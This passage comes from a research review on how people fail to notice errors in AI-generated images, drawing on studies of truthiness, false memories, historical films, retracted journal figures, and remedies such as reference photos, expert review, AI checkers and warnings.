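Belief averaged 4.14 for false headlines and 4.81 for true ones. Each extra point of realism was associated with 0.36 points more belief in a false headline, and each extra point of evidence with 0.29. Two extra points of realism were associated with 0.72 points more belief, close to the average gap of 0.67 between false and true headlines.

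The experiment doesn't prove that realistic pictures made people believe the headlines. Each headline always appeared with the same picture, so the experiment can't show whether a more realistic picture, or no picture, would have changed how many people believed it. A picture of an ordinary flood may look more realistic than one of a bizarre animal, but a headline about a flood is also easier to believe.

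The researchers then told participants which headlines were false. Belief in those headlines fell to 2.13, and the correction worked about equally well whether or not the picture had been convincing. The AI researcher Toby Walsh is more pessimistic in Wise (2025), *Fears history is being rewritten with AI technology*, saying "We can't 'unsee' images." People probably will remember the Pope in a white puffer jacket, but they can remember the picture as a fake. Getting a correction issued is harder, because no one will correct a worksheet without knowing it is wrong.

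Rating the pictures first may also have slightly reduced belief in the false headlines. A separate group of 150 people who skipped that step rated the false headlines 4.41 on average, compared with 4.14 in the first group, and believed the true ones about as much.

### Pictures that add no evidence

A photograph can make a claim seem truer even when it provides no evidence about whether the claim is true. Zhang, Newman and Schwarz (2021) give the example of the false statement that the liquid metal in a thermometer is magnesium. A photograph of a thermometer doesn't show what the metal is, but people are more likely to accept statements of this kind when a photograph like this accompanies them. Psychologists call this effect "truthiness", a word they borrowed from the comedian Stephen Colbert.

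In the original experiments, students saw the names of celebrities, some with a photograph of the person at work. Half of the students judged whether each celebrity was alive, and the other half judged whether each was dead. The photographs made both groups more likely to say yes. The effect was clear only for celebrities the students barely knew, which suggests that people who know little about a subject may be especially susceptible to it.

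A picture can continue to affect what people believe after they stop seeing it. In *The effect of nonprobative photographs on truthiness persists over time* (2013), people judged the same trivia claims again 48 hours later without any photographs, and they were still more likely to judge a claim true if it had first appeared with one.

*Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings* reports that other researchers have replicated the truthiness effect several times. It also reports that a related effect, in which brain images make neuroscience articles more persuasive, largely disappeared in a big replication.

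Truthiness also depends on contrast between claims. *Truthiness and falsiness of trivia claims depend on judgmental contexts* reports that the effect disappeared when each person saw only claims with related photographs, only claims with unrelated ones or only claims without any. People seem to favour claims that are easier to take in than those around them. Later experiments by Zhang and colleagues support this explanation over the idea that people mistake the photograph for evidence. If so, a generated picture may make its caption more believable when it is the only picture in a handout than when the handout is fully illustrated.

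None of these experiments used generated images, and the photographs showed their subjects accurately. A wrong picture of banku might do more harm, since it could give the viewer a false idea of the dish and make a false caption easier to accept. Nobody seems to have tested the two effects together.

### Remembering the wrong version

AI-edited pictures can distort people's memory of the originals. In *Synthetic Human Memories*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2024) showed a set of 24 images to 200 people. After an unrelated task, one group saw the same images again, a second saw AI-edited versions, a third saw AI videos made from the originals, and a fourth saw AI videos made from the edited versions. The edits included adding soldiers to a scene and removing visible effects of climate change.

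In a test of memory for the original images, people who had seen AI-edited versions reported significantly more false memories than people who had seen the originals twice. Those who had seen videos of the edited images showed the strongest effect, reporting 2.05 times as many false memories and more confidence in them.

The people in the experiment had already seen the correct picture. Someone who has never seen the subject has no correct memory to distort, so the wrong picture is the first one they learn. The experiment better matches a user who looks up a few photographs of a place and then generates pictures of it, as the participants in the heritage workshop did. A month later, such a user may not know which rooftop came from a photograph and which from Stable Diffusion.

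#### What students learn from historical films

People can also learn an error from a picture even when they have the correct information in writing. The best evidence comes from research on Hollywood films. In *Using Popular Films to Enhance Classroom Learning*, a 2009 paper, Andrew Butler and colleagues had students study accurate texts about historical topics and watch film clips about the same topics. Each clip agreed with the text on some points and contradicted it on another. In *The Last Samurai*, for example, American soldiers come to train the Japanese army, but Japan actually hired French advisers. The two experiments included 108 students in total, according to Live Science's *Students Recall More Hollywood than History*.

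A week later, the students answered questions about the texts. Where film and text matched, students who had seen the clip recalled about 50% more than those who had only read the text (Washington University in St. Louis, *Historical movies help students learn*). Where the two differed, students gave the film's version up to half the time. Some were confident in these wrong answers and thought they had read them in the text (Jarrett, 2009, *Movies like Elizabeth I can help students learn history*). A general warning about inaccurate films did not help, but a warning about the specific error removed most or all of the film's misleading effect.

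Duke University's *Historical Inaccuracies In Movies Can Hinder Learning* (2012) describes a follow-up in which 36 students caught only 35% of the films' errors. Students asked to look for errors still absorbed as many of them as students who simply watched.

A teacher who puts an inaccurate generated picture next to an accurate paragraph creates a similar conflict. The effect may be weaker, because a five-minute clip has actors and a story, while a worksheet picture may get a two-second glance. But students know that Hollywood makes things up, and they have less reason to expect made-up details in a worksheet.

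#### Are pictures worse than words?

Pictures don't always distort memory more than text does. In *Face/Off*, researchers showed people either deepfake clips or written descriptions of film remakes that were never made. Many people "remembered" the remakes, but the clips produced no more false memories than the text did. In an older experiment described in the paper, 80% of people formed a false memory of a childhood balloon ride after reading a misleading text, compared with 50% after seeing a doctored photograph. One possible reason is that people who read about an event have to imagine it themselves.

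A false sentence may do as much damage as a false picture, but a teacher has to write the sentence and might notice the mistake while doing so. An image generator adds false details that the teacher didn't ask for and may never think about.

### Four figures that journals retracted

The best-documented cases of people accepting wrong images that it was their job to check involve scientific figures. In all four cases below, readers publicly pointed out the problems after publication.

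| Image | Journal and date of publication | What was wrong | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagram of a rat | *Frontiers in Cell and Developmental Biology*, 13 February 2024 | Impossible anatomy, nonsense labels | Retracted within days |
| Anatomical drawing in a paper on alkaline water | *Medicine*, 12 July 2024 | Wrong anatomy | Retracted the same year |
| Diagram about autism diagnosis | *Scientific Reports*, 19 November 2025 | Merged bodies, nonsense labels | Retracted in December 2025 |
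| Photograph of material from a patient's airways | *New England Journal of Medicine*, 18 April 2026 | Jumbled numbers on a ruler | Retracted on 29 April 2026 |

An AI-generated image of a rat appeared in *Cellular functions of spermatogonial stem cells in relation to JAK/STAT signaling pathway* (Guo, Dong and Hao, 2024), a review of research on sperm stem cells. The rat had a penis taller than its body, and the image had labels such as "dck", according to Popular Science's *A ridiculous AI-generated rat penis made it into a peer-reviewed journal*. The authors openly credited the image to Midjourney.

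The journal accepted the paper 41 days after receiving it. In *Frontiers statement concerning the article "Cellular functions of spermatogonial stem cells"* (2024), the publisher explains that one reviewer objected to the figures and asked for changes. The authors never responded, and the journal published the paper anyway.

The paper's three other generated figures were supposed to show how signals travel inside cells. A reader needs no training to see that the rat is absurd, but judging those diagrams takes some knowledge of cell biology. Without the rat, they might have stayed in the journal much longer. *Retraction* (2024), the official notice, lists no specific errors, so a student who had copied an arrow from one of the diagrams could learn that the paper was unreliable but not what the arrow should have shown. In the film experiments, only a specific warning worked, which suggests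 that the missing detail matters.

The journal's page now has almost 500,000 views. Most visitors presumably came to laugh at the rat, so the view count is a poor measure of how many people the image misled.

The same thing happened to the alkaline water paper a few months later. Its drawing attracted attention on social media before the journal retracted the paper, according to the Chinese periodical Medical Research & Publication (2024).

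The autism diagram passed more checks than the rat image did. It showed a parent fused to a slab, a bicycle with an odd seat and the words "Factor Fexcectorn". *Riding the Autism Bicycle to Retraction Town* reports that the editor of *Scientific Reports* blamed human error and said two reviewers had supported the paper's acceptance after two rounds of review. Critics raised concerns about the diagram on PubPeer, a website where readers discuss published papers. The journal took nine days to add a warning to the paper, according to Emory University's *Medical Frymbial*.

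#### An edited ruler

The *New England Journal of Medicine* case is different because the photograph showed a real patient's condition. Retraction Watch's *NEJM retracts case study for AI-manipulated imagery* (2026) describes the retracted report on an 87-year-old man with lung damage from a forest fire. The photograph showed large black casts from his airways with a measuring tape above them. The authors had used an AI tool to move the tape, and a PubPeer commenter noticed that the numbers on the tape made no sense.

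The authors said the tape was crooked because they took the picture during an emergency. They said they had not known the journal's rules, had changed nothing clinical, and had sent the journal the original images. They broke the rules by not disclosing the edit, but nothing in the public record shows that they invented a finding or meant to deceive anyone.

The authors wanted a straighter tape, but the tool also changed the numbers on it, much as a generator fills in what a prompt leaves open. They had evidently noticed, since one of them told Retraction Watch that they could easily have fixed the numbers but left them unchanged to keep the data authentic. They are therefore a poor example of users who can't see an error. The journal is a better example, although anyone who can count could have caught this mistake.

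### Biology lessons that nobody checked

Unlike journal articles, teaching videos can be posted online by anyone without review. In *AI-Generated "Slop" in Online Biomedical Science Educational Videos*, Jones, Newman and colleagues (2025) investigated how many were careless AI products. They searched YouTube and TikTok in early 2025 for ten topics that first-year medical students find hard, such as the urea cycle, and screened 1,082 videos. One researcher watched at least 30 seconds of each, or the whole video if it was shorter, and flagged any with signs of AI. Three reviewers then watched the flagged videos in full.

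They classed 57 videos, or 5.3%, as slop, which they define as mostly AI-made material with little apparent human care for whether it is accurate or helpful. The definition doesn't depend on motive, so a well-meaning teacher who checks nothing can make slop, as can someone who only wants advertising money.

Most of the slop was in short videos. On YouTube, 37 of the 279 Shorts were slop (13%), compared with 10 of the 535 longer videos (2%). A student who revises by scrolling through Shorts would therefore see a much higher share of slop than the overall figure.

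Jones and colleagues sorted the problems in these videos, plus six that they had found separately, into 16 types. Several concern sound, language or editing. The ones that matter most for images are these:

| Type of problem | Example |
|---|---|
| Meaningless graphics | A bubble-like vesicle stuck inside a cell membrane, which is physically impossible |
| Irregular text | A metabolic diagram with garbled labels; "eectron" for "electron" |
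| Mismatched sound and picture | A model of DNA on screen while the narrator discusses proteins |
| Factual inaccuracies | A narrator who treats "primary" and "secondary" as kinds of protein, when they are levels of a protein's structure |

A student might realize from the garbled labels that something is wrong, but the DNA model wouldn't raise the same suspicion, because it may be an accurate picture of DNA. A beginner who doesn't yet know what DNA or a protein looks like could believe that it shows a protein.

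The researchers found no significant difference in popularity between the slop and the other videos, although the slop sample was small. Of the 47 slop videos on YouTube, 37 had no comments. A viewer who checked the comments for corrections would usually have found none, and might have taken that as a sign that the video was accurate.

These videos can also cause trouble for later users. Jones and colleagues warn that the videos will stay online and may end up in the training data of future AI models. They could also turn up in image and video searches. A student who checks a generated diagram against a search result might then be comparing it with another AI-generated image.

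### Photographs of events that nobody photographed

Fake historical photographs are harder to trace, because the people who post them rarely explain how they made them. In April 2025, Wise reported on a Facebook "history" page that had posted an image captioned "liberation of the Auschwitz camp". The prisoners in it were well fed and well dressed, unlike those in genuine photographs from 1945. The same page showed Nancy Green, a Black woman born into slavery who became the face of Aunt Jemima pancakes, as a white woman.

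Most adults would probably find the Auschwitz picture strange, but a twelve-year-old who has just heard of the camp might not. Victoria Grace Richardson-Walden, who directs a research group on Holocaust memory, told Wise that such distortions lend support to Holocaust deniers. Even a viewer who doesn't doubt that the Holocaust happened can be misled about how prisoners looked, and deniers can use the same picture to argue that conditions weren't so bad.

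Nobody has shown that the page meant to deceive people about the Holocaust. Its owner may have wanted followers, typed a short prompt and posted whatever came out. The purpose is clearer in other cases. Wise describes pro-Kremlin groups that used AI to make images of Second World War soldiers alongside Russian forces in Ukraine. A researcher interpreted the images as an effort to justify the invasion. Viewers who accept such a picture rely on it too much, but the people behind it don't, because they know it is false.

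DW's *Fact check* (2026) examined three AI videos of historical scenes. One showed Pompeii in Roman times, and hardly anyone will take that for real footage. The second turned the famous photograph of US soldiers raising a flag on Iwo Jima into a moving scene. The third claimed to be security-camera footage of the Chernobyl explosion in 1986. Security cameras existed by then, so a viewer would have to know that no footage of that moment survives. (The caption "Momemnt of Explosion" was some help.)

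The Pompeii video may teach something false even to viewers who know that the Romans had no cameras, because they can treat it as a reconstruction and assume that the clothes are accurate. DW noted that the woman in it looked far too modern. Roland Meyer, a media scholar at the University of Zurich, told DW that AI pictures of the past mostly repeat the clichés of earlier depictions. Such pictures will therefore look right to people who know a period mainly from films.

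Neither Wise nor DW reports how many people believed the pictures. Likes and shares wouldn't show this, because people share things they find moving, funny or outrageous as well as things they believe.

### Pictures of things for sale

The harm from a wrong picture is easier to see when someone has paid for what it shows. In February 2024, families in Glasgow paid up to £35 a ticket for a Willy Wonka-themed event that the organisers had advertised with AI-generated pictures of a candy wonderland. They found a sparsely decorated warehouse, and the event closed on its first day.

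In 2025, a hotel worker in the Malaysian state of Perak said that an elderly couple had come to ride a cable car they had seen in a video. The video was AI-generated, and there was no cable car. The story seems to rest on the worker's account alone.

These people would have needed information from outside the picture, such as a map or a review from someone who had been there. An expert on Kasavu sarees can see that a saree in an image is wrong, but knowing about sweets or cable cars would not have protected these people, because no visitor can tell from a picture what a warehouse will contain at a later date.

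### Why known cases cannot give a rate

Like the complaints on Reddit, all of these cases are public because somebody noticed them. In *Anyone can fake a scientific image with AI, tricking even academic journals*, the communication researcher Li (2026) calls the retracted papers "likely just the tip of the iceberg" and worries most about realistic pictures that subtly distort scientific details. That is plausible, but we can't use the cases people noticed to estimate how many they missed.

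The publicly known cases don't show what a typical wrong figure looks like, because readers catch absurd errors more often than subtle ones. Suppose, using invented numbers, that journals have published 1,000 wrong AI-generated figures, of which 50 are absurd and 950 are subtle. If readers catch 90% of the absurd ones and 2% of the subtle ones, the public hears about 45 absurd figures and 19 subtle ones. About 70% of the known cases are then absurd, although only 5% of all the wrong figures are.

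If generators improved and produced only 10 absurd figures, with the same 950 subtle ones, readers would catch 9 absurd figures and 19 subtle ones, and the number of known cases would drop from 64 to 28. Anyone counting retractions would conclude that the problem had shrunk by more than half, although the number of wrong figures had fallen by only 4%.

The teaching-video study is better in this respect because the researchers counted all the videos they screened, including those with nothing wrong. Their 5.3% is therefore a real rate, but only of careless videos that looked AI-made. They note that they probably missed better-looking ones, and that their automated search did not follow the platforms' suggestions, which may have led to more slop. They also did not measure how many well-made AI videos contained errors, because videos without obvious signs of AI never reached the second stage.

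Some wrong images will never be publicly documented. If a teacher prints thirty copies of a worksheet showing a Roman soldier in the wrong sandals, there is no journal to retract it and no comment section where a stranger might object. If neither the teacher nor the pupils notice the mistake, the teacher may use the worksheet again the next year.

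## What helps users catch mistakes?

A teacher who wants to catch the wrong sandals in an AI-generated image of a Roman soldier has to find out what the right ones looked like. The remedies that seem to work best supply that knowledge through an expert, a trusted picture or a warning that names the error. Telling people to be careful helps much less when they don't know the subject. However, much of the evidence covers whether people like a remedy or how well software performs on its own, which doesn't show whether users find more errors.

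### Comparing the image with a trusted picture

If the teacher puts a museum photograph next to the generated image of a Roman soldier, anyone can try to check the image by comparing the two, even without knowing Roman history.

Some researchers already provide reference photographs when they ask people to judge images of unfamiliar subjects. *RusCode* (2025), a set of test prompts about Russian culture, includes a photograph for each prompt so that people unfamiliar with the culture can see whether a generator got it right. The raters in *ImageRAG* (2025) saw a real example of each rare subject beside the generated versions. Both projects assume that the photographs help, and the survey by Rege and colleagues could be used to check this. Its raters first judged, without seeing photographs of the named artefact, how likely an image was to show it. They separately judged how closely the image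 resembled four real photographs. Among people who had never heard of the artefact, the difference between the two ratings would give a rough idea of what the photographs add.

A classroom study by Luo, Ge and colleagues (2026), *Learning ophthalmic anatomy with AI-generated visual resource*, tested an exercise in which students compared correct images with flawed AI-generated ones. It involved 121 second-year students at two universities in Shanghai. The 63 medical students had taken general anatomy but not eye anatomy, and the other 58 had studied no anatomy. After a 20-minute lecture on the eye, some classes spent ten minutes on three pairs of images. Each pair had one correct image and one that the researchers had made with Gemini 3.0 Pro to include a single error, such as blood vessels in a spot on the retina that has none, or missing fibres around the lens. Students looked for the error,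 and then the instructor pointed it out. The remaining classes labelled ordinary diagrams and checked their answers against a key.

| | Medical, image pairs | Medical, labelling | Non-medical, image pairs | Non-medical, labelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge test, adjusted for earlier score (0–100) | 72.8 | 72.6 | 68.6 | 60.2 |
| Satisfaction (1–10) | 9.4 | 9.1 | 9.2 | 7.5 |
| Rating of own performance (0–10) | 9.2 | 8.9 | 7.8 | 6.0 |

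Neither difference in knowledge was statistically significant. For the non-medical students, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from zero to a 17-point gain, so the study was too small to rule out a useful benefit. It also assigned whole classes rather than individuals, and the two exercises differed in other ways besides their pictures.

Luo and colleagues tested students on anatomy, not on images, so the results don't show whether the exercise made students better at catching mistakes. The researchers don't report how many of the three errors students found, and they didn't show students new images afterwards. The exercise was also much easier than real life, because students knew which image was wrong and had the correct one beside it.

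The non-medical students who compared images were more satisfied and thought they had performed better, but it was not clear that they knew more. A novice who feels competent after such an exercise might be too quick to vouch for the next picture of an eye.

Users also need reference images they can trust, but image searches may return AI-generated pictures. Even a good photograph lets users check only some details. It can show the shape of a snake boat's stern, but not whether people go boating at a gurdwara.

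### Visiting the place

People who visit a place can pick up facts they would never have thought to look up. Huang and Poon (2026), in *SuperSkillsStack*, analysed written reflections from 80 teams of design students. Each team studied a real site, such as a clinic, a park or a hawker centre (a food court with many small stalls), and interviewed or observed the people who used it. The teams could use AI tools if they wanted.

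Several teams caught AI errors because they had visited the site. One rejected generated images that "didn't match the site layout", and others redrew inaccurate maps by hand. Some had decided in advance not to use AI for site analysis. That seems sensible, because people who first form their own impression of a place can compare the image with it.

The teams' reflections are weak evidence that site visits improve error detection. The course asked teams to describe situations where AI had not worked well and what they did about it, so the reflections were bound to contain success stories. Teams couldn't report errors they had missed, and there was no comparison group without site visits. Most of the quoted examples are also about AI text rather than images.

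When an image shows something users can't go and see for themselves, such as Boston in the 1850s or the inside of a heart, they have to rely on someone who has studied it.

### Expert and community review

Expert review can almost certainly catch mistakes in generated images, since most of what is known about these mistakes comes from people with the right knowledge checking the images. But it takes a lot of work. For their ten-minute exercise, Luo and colleagues had two experts each examine 18 candidate images, and kept only six. The rejected images had unintended errors, didn't clearly show the intended error or didn't look like plausible eyes. The experts initially disagreed about three of the 18, so a single reviewer might have let some of those through.

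In their review of biomedical images, Wang, Song and colleagues say the safest way to use generators at present is to have an expert direct the work. They recommend that teams record the prompt and model version, check each structure in the picture, correct the picture by hand and disclose how they made it. This takes reviewers' time, and someone has to be clearly responsible for the result.

People cannot check every AI-generated image. At one minute per image, reviewing the 4 billion that OpenAI's products generate each week would take 67 million hours, or the full working week of about 1.7 million people. Review makes more sense for images that many people will use. Luo and colleagues suggest shared banks of expert-checked images, which would let one careful check serve hundreds of classrooms.

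#### What a checklist can do

A checklist can make a review more consistent, but a general one doesn't supply the facts reviewers need to check an image. Schön, Brünner and Ebner (2026), in *Evaluation of AI Generated Educational Illustrations*, propose a checklist for students writing bachelor's theses. Reviewers rate four things from 1 to 3: whether the image adequately shows the central concepts, is free of artefacts and impossible geometry, has readable and correct labels, and suits its educational purpose.

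A reviewer who doesn't know the subject could give an attractive picture of the wrong sandals full marks on all four criteria in Schön and colleagues' checklist. They therefore require the reviewer to know the subject, and they insist that AI tools must not replace the reviewer's judgement. The checklist is an untested proposal. Checklists written for a particular object, such as those Johnson and colleagues built with people who use braille or wear sarees, include some of the knowledge an outsider lacks.

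#### Who does the work, and who benefits

Community review can also exploit reviewers when they fix a company's product without pay. The people best placed to correct pictures of a small culture are often the ones image generators serve worst. Research projects do pay, but their rates vary widely. Rege and colleagues paid their survey workers 8 dollars an hour, the minimum their recruitment platform allowed, while *Jury Duty* paid annotators fluent in both American and Chinese culture 20 dollars.

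Paying reviewers better would solve only part of the problem. A small community may get the same requests repeatedly, and some members may not want companies to use their knowledge of a religious festival at all. One paid reviewer can't consent for everyone, and one Pakistani can't speak for how all of Pakistan celebrates Nauroz.

### Asking another AI model

Users can give the picture to an AI checker and ask whether anything is wrong, which costs much less than asking an expert. If the checker is accurate on the subject, it can find errors that the user doesn't know enough to spot.

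Moin, Nasir and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Assessment of Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models in Creating Medical Illustrations*, using the corneal transplant drawings described earlier, which two AI tools and one of the researchers had made. ChatGPT-4o scored each drawing out of 15 on the same five criteria that the four human reviewers used.

| Drawings by | Human reviewers | ChatGPT-4o |
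|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3 | 4.4 | 10 |
| Medical illustration tool | 5.6 | 10 |
| A researcher | 14.6 | 15 |

ChatGPT-4o correctly rated the human drawings above the generated ones. But a user with only the generated drawing would have seen it score two-thirds of the marks, when human reviewers gave it about a third. Every generated image had obvious faults, with extra irises or whole eyes inside an eye. Wang, Song and colleagues list a second study, on laser eye surgery, in which the same model overrated AI images.

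Two small studies of an old model are weak evidence of how well current ones check anatomy. Newer models can still give too few low ratings. *Jury Duty* asked six of them to rate 626 images from 1 to 5, using questions chosen because Americans and Chinese people might answer them differently, such as how good a convenience-store meal looks. On 213 items the American annotators' consensus was 2 or lower, but only 10% to 24% of each model's ratings were that low. Telling the models to answer as an American raised this to at most 27%, and showing them example ratings did not help.

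This was a test of taste, and a model that rates a picture of a sandwich too highly may still recognise invalid braille. But when people ask a model to "rate this picture", a 3 may be close to the worst mark it gives. They would probably do better to ask specific questions, such as how many columns of dots each braille cell has.

#### Checkers that can search

A checker with web search doesn't have to rely on what it learned in training. *EviScene* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,527 images of situations that the record either supports or contradicts, with generated images in both groups. Each model judged the images by sight alone, then again with tools for searching the web, reading pages and comparing images with reference pictures.

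| Model | True images accepted, by sight → with search | False images rejected | Right verdict with adequate reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80% → 84% | 72% → 72% | 4% → 50% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 72% → 84% | 80% → 79% | 9% → 43% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 29% → 30% | 97% → 95% | 6% → 33% |

Search did little for GPT-5.5's verdicts but a great deal for its reasons. Good reasons may matter more to a user, because a verdict has to be taken on trust, while anyone can open a cited page and look. Even so, the models gave a right verdict with adequate reasons at most about half the time. (Gemini 3.7 Flash graded the reasons, including its own.)

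Gemini 3.1 Pro was very good at detecting false images, but it also rejected about 70% of the true ones, so a user who relied on it would discard most of their good images.

Even a balanced checker raises many false alarms when most pictures are correct. Suppose 10 pictures in 100 are wrong, and Gemini 3.7 Flash with search performs as it did in the test. It rejects about 8 of the 10 wrong pictures, but also about 14 of the 90 correct ones, so nearly two-thirds of its rejections are mistakes. If half the pictures are wrong, about one rejection in six is a mistake. Users are therefore best off treating a rejection as a reason to read the evidence.

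The errors in this test are also of a kind that web search can help catch. One picture showed a museum as open when, according to records, it was at an earlier stage of construction. Users can check that on a news page, but they may not find out there how the pleats of a Kasavu saree should fall.

Checkers can also send their findings back to the generator. *FAGER* (2026) describes one that tests an image against facts and then writes instructions for editing or regenerating it. The researchers tested whether the checker ranked real photographs at least as highly as generated pictures of the same subject. A checker could partly pass this test by ranking pictures higher when they look like photographs, so the result doesn't prove that it detects false details. Successful corrections give the user a better picture without the user having to notice any errors, but fixing only the obvious errors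 makes the rest harder to spot.

### Changing the generator

#### Giving it a reference picture

A reference can help the image generator as well as the user. *It's Always 10:10* (2026) tests this with clocks, which anyone who can tell the time can check. Image models tend to draw clocks showing ten past ten, whatever time the user wants. The researchers tested 52 models with three clocks in each image. Writing the time in digits helped, but most images from the 20 current models still had at least one wrong clock. Carefully describing the hands did no better than using digits, as far as the researchers could tell. Adding a drawing of the correct dial raised the share of fully correct images by 37 percentage points in the main study, and by 22 points among the models they also tested on a second platform.

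The user had to know what the right dial looked like, and an outsider asking for a picture of a snake boat lacks that kind of knowledge. Searching for a photograph can fill the gap. *Open Multimodal Retrieval-Augmented Factual Image Generation* (2025) found that collecting both text and pictures from the web consistently made generated images more factual.

Searching for everything can backfire, though. Wang, Feng and colleagues compared three approaches on prompts that did or did not need outside knowledge. An AI judge scored the results from 0 to 100. These are the scores for Qwen-Image-2:

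| Prompts | No search | Search for every gap | Selective search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need no outside knowledge | 71 | 60 | 77 |
| Need reference pictures | 37 | 45 | 49 |
| Need facts from text | 23 | 32 | 34 |

Sometimes a retrieved picture replaced something the model already drew correctly. In other cases the model copied far more from the reference than it needed, including the layout. Selective search avoided much of this, but the comparison overstates its benefit because a second AI model also picked the better of the versions made with and without search. Even the best scores on prompts that needed knowledge stayed below 50.

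Finding reference pictures takes care when a subject is new or easily confused with others. Li and colleagues built a system that identifies the subject from text, checks candidate pictures against several sources and crops them to show only the subject. It was the best at finding references of the systems they compared.

These experiments evaluate the pictures but don't test what users notice in them. Products could help users more directly by showing the retrieved photograph next to the generated image. If the search returned last season's football kit, the user might see the date on the source page. If the generator drew the right kit badly, the user could compare the image with the photograph.

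#### Marking what it is unsure of

A generator could also warn users when a prompt is unfamiliar. *EMoE* (2025) estimates uncertainty by comparing the outputs of several components of a model. These outputs vary more when the prompt is unfamiliar. *Towards Understanding and Quantifying Uncertainty for Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) has another AI model caption the finished picture, then measures how much the caption differs from the prompt.

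Both signals could easily miss a plausible error. If every component draws bacon and eggs for "standard breakfast", their agreement will look like confidence. A generic dumpling may get the caption "African dumplings on a plate", which is close enough to pass as a match for a request for Ghanaian dumplings. A user who sees only a single score for the whole image can't tell whether to check the dumpling or the bowl.

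*Proactive Agents for Multi-Turn Text-to-Image Generation Under Uncertainty* (2024) presents one system that has been tested with users, an image generator that asks questions before it draws and shows its assumptions in a diagram the user can edit. At least 90% of participants found it helpful. However, the system addresses uncertainty about what the user wants, which helps less when the user doesn't know what is accurate. Someone planning a birthday card can say whether the dog should be brown, but someone unfamiliar with the Chundan Vallam can only guess how its stern should look, and the generator will then draw the guess. The diagram would still show that user which details the generator had filled in, and therefore which ones to look up.

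#### Declining to draw

The most cautious image generator would sometimes refuse a request because it lacked the knowledge to fulfill it, which today's models cannot do. *Delineating Knowledge Boundaries for Honest Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes training a related kind of model, which answers questions about pictures, to decline when it can see the picture clearly but lacks enough knowledge of the subject.

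When a generator can't draw one detail reliably, a note such as "I don't have a reliable picture of banku, so this shows a generic dumpling" would often be more useful than a refusal. Refusal would protect even users who know nothing about the subject and check nothing. But usually only part of an image is unreliable. A generator may draw a dumpling, a bowl and a table correctly and be wrong only about how banku looks. If it refused every prompt with one doubtful detail, users would lose many good pictures and probably switch to a product that refuses less often. The note depends on the generator detecting what it can't draw reliably, which is harder than adding the note.

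### Warnings and prompts to slow down

Most AI products carry a notice such as "AI can make mistakes". In May 2025, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues asked 1,503 US adults about these notices (*Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, 2026). Respondents highlighted the words they found helpful or unhelpful in sample notices. They disliked general warnings and preferred advice on checking the results and giving feedback.

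A general warning may tell people what they already know, since 70% of respondents said generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. About three-quarters of those who answered a question about checking said they check its output at least some of the time. These are self-reported attitudes and habits, mostly formed by using chatbots. The warnings people like might not be the ones that help them catch mistakes.

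*The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026), an exploratory survey of 52 people, suggests that a disclaimer can even reassure users. Some participants took it as a sign that the AI was honest about its limits. The survey used short texts rather than images, and its main measure is hard to trust because participants rated the disclaimer's influence on them at 3.12 out of 5 even when there was no disclaimer, compared with 3.40 when it was in bold. The survey can't establish how common this reassurance is, but the idea is worth testing properly.

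#### General and specific warnings

The best comparison of general and specific warnings comes from the research on historical films, where only specific warnings worked. That makes sense if users miss mistakes mainly because they lack the knowledge to spot them. With the warning "Braille cells have two columns of dots, and image generators often get this wrong," a sighted user can check a convincing image of a braille device by counting the columns, whereas "This image may contain errors" gives them nothing specific to check.

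Somebody has to know about the error before they can write the second warning. Audits such as the one by Johnson and colleagues already list common errors, and a product could show the relevant ones whenever a prompt mentions braille. That would help only with audited subjects, and developers would have to update the warnings as their models change.

Any warning can also make people reject correct pictures. In an invented example, a user who cannot verify pictures sees 100 of them, 30 of which are wrong, and accepts 90% of both the correct and the wrong ones. After a general warning, the user becomes more suspicious of every picture and accepts only 70% of both kinds. The user now accepts 21 wrong pictures instead of 27, but also rejects 21 correct pictures instead of 7. The accepted pictures are no more accurate than before, since 30% of them are still wrong.

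Evidence from related tasks is mixed on whether helping users catch mistakes also makes them doubt accurate content. In the study by Guo and colleagues, rating a picture's realism first hardly changed belief in true headlines. But blind people who heard several descriptions also challenged correct claims more often. Players of a training game tested by Geissler and colleagues recognised fewer real photographs.

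A good test of a warning has to count both the incorrect images users accept and the correct ones they reject. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) lists a text experiment that comes close to this. The experiment used law-school admission questions and number estimates to compare a disclaimer, highlighting and an answer that the AI only implied, and it measured appropriate reliance as well as overreliance. Researchers could use the same approach with correct and incorrect images.

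#### Giving people time to think

Some tools encourage people to reflect before they choose an image. The one in *Seeing Twice* (2025) shows eight images from each of up to four generators side by side, with questions to think about. A user who sees 32 pictures of Sri Lanka is much more likely to notice that none includes a railway station than a user who sees only one picture. But someone who doesn't expect a railway station may not notice that it's missing, and generators trained on similar pictures may all leave it out.

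*Agonistic Image Generation* (2025) compared how much four interfaces made people reflect during sessions of about an hour, in which they assembled a collage on a subject they had chosen. Reflection could lead someone to question a stereotype or look something up, but, as the emissions experiment showed, people can take their time and still miss errors they lack the knowledge to see.

### When people have been shown to catch errors

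Several conditions have helped people catch errors, but not all of the evidence comes from generated images.

| Condition | Who caught errors | What limits the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The viewer knows the subject | Specialists and community members who audited generated images | They were looking for errors, often in difficult subjects |
| The viewer has visited the place | Design students | They described their own successes, mostly with AI text |
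| A warning names the error | Students who watched historical films | The films were not AI-generated, and the researchers already knew the errors |
| The display makes a contradiction easy to see | People solving mazes with an AI's help, and blind people comparing descriptions | Everything needed to check a maze is on the page, and descriptions can agree on something false |

The other remedies are putting a reference photograph beside a generated image, giving users an AI checker that searches the web, marking uncertain details and training generators to decline. Support for these comes from tests of software, users' opinions or plausible reasoning. The reference photograph is probably the best option for an ordinary user. It is easy to add, especially if the product has already searched for one, and it shows users what the real subject looks like.
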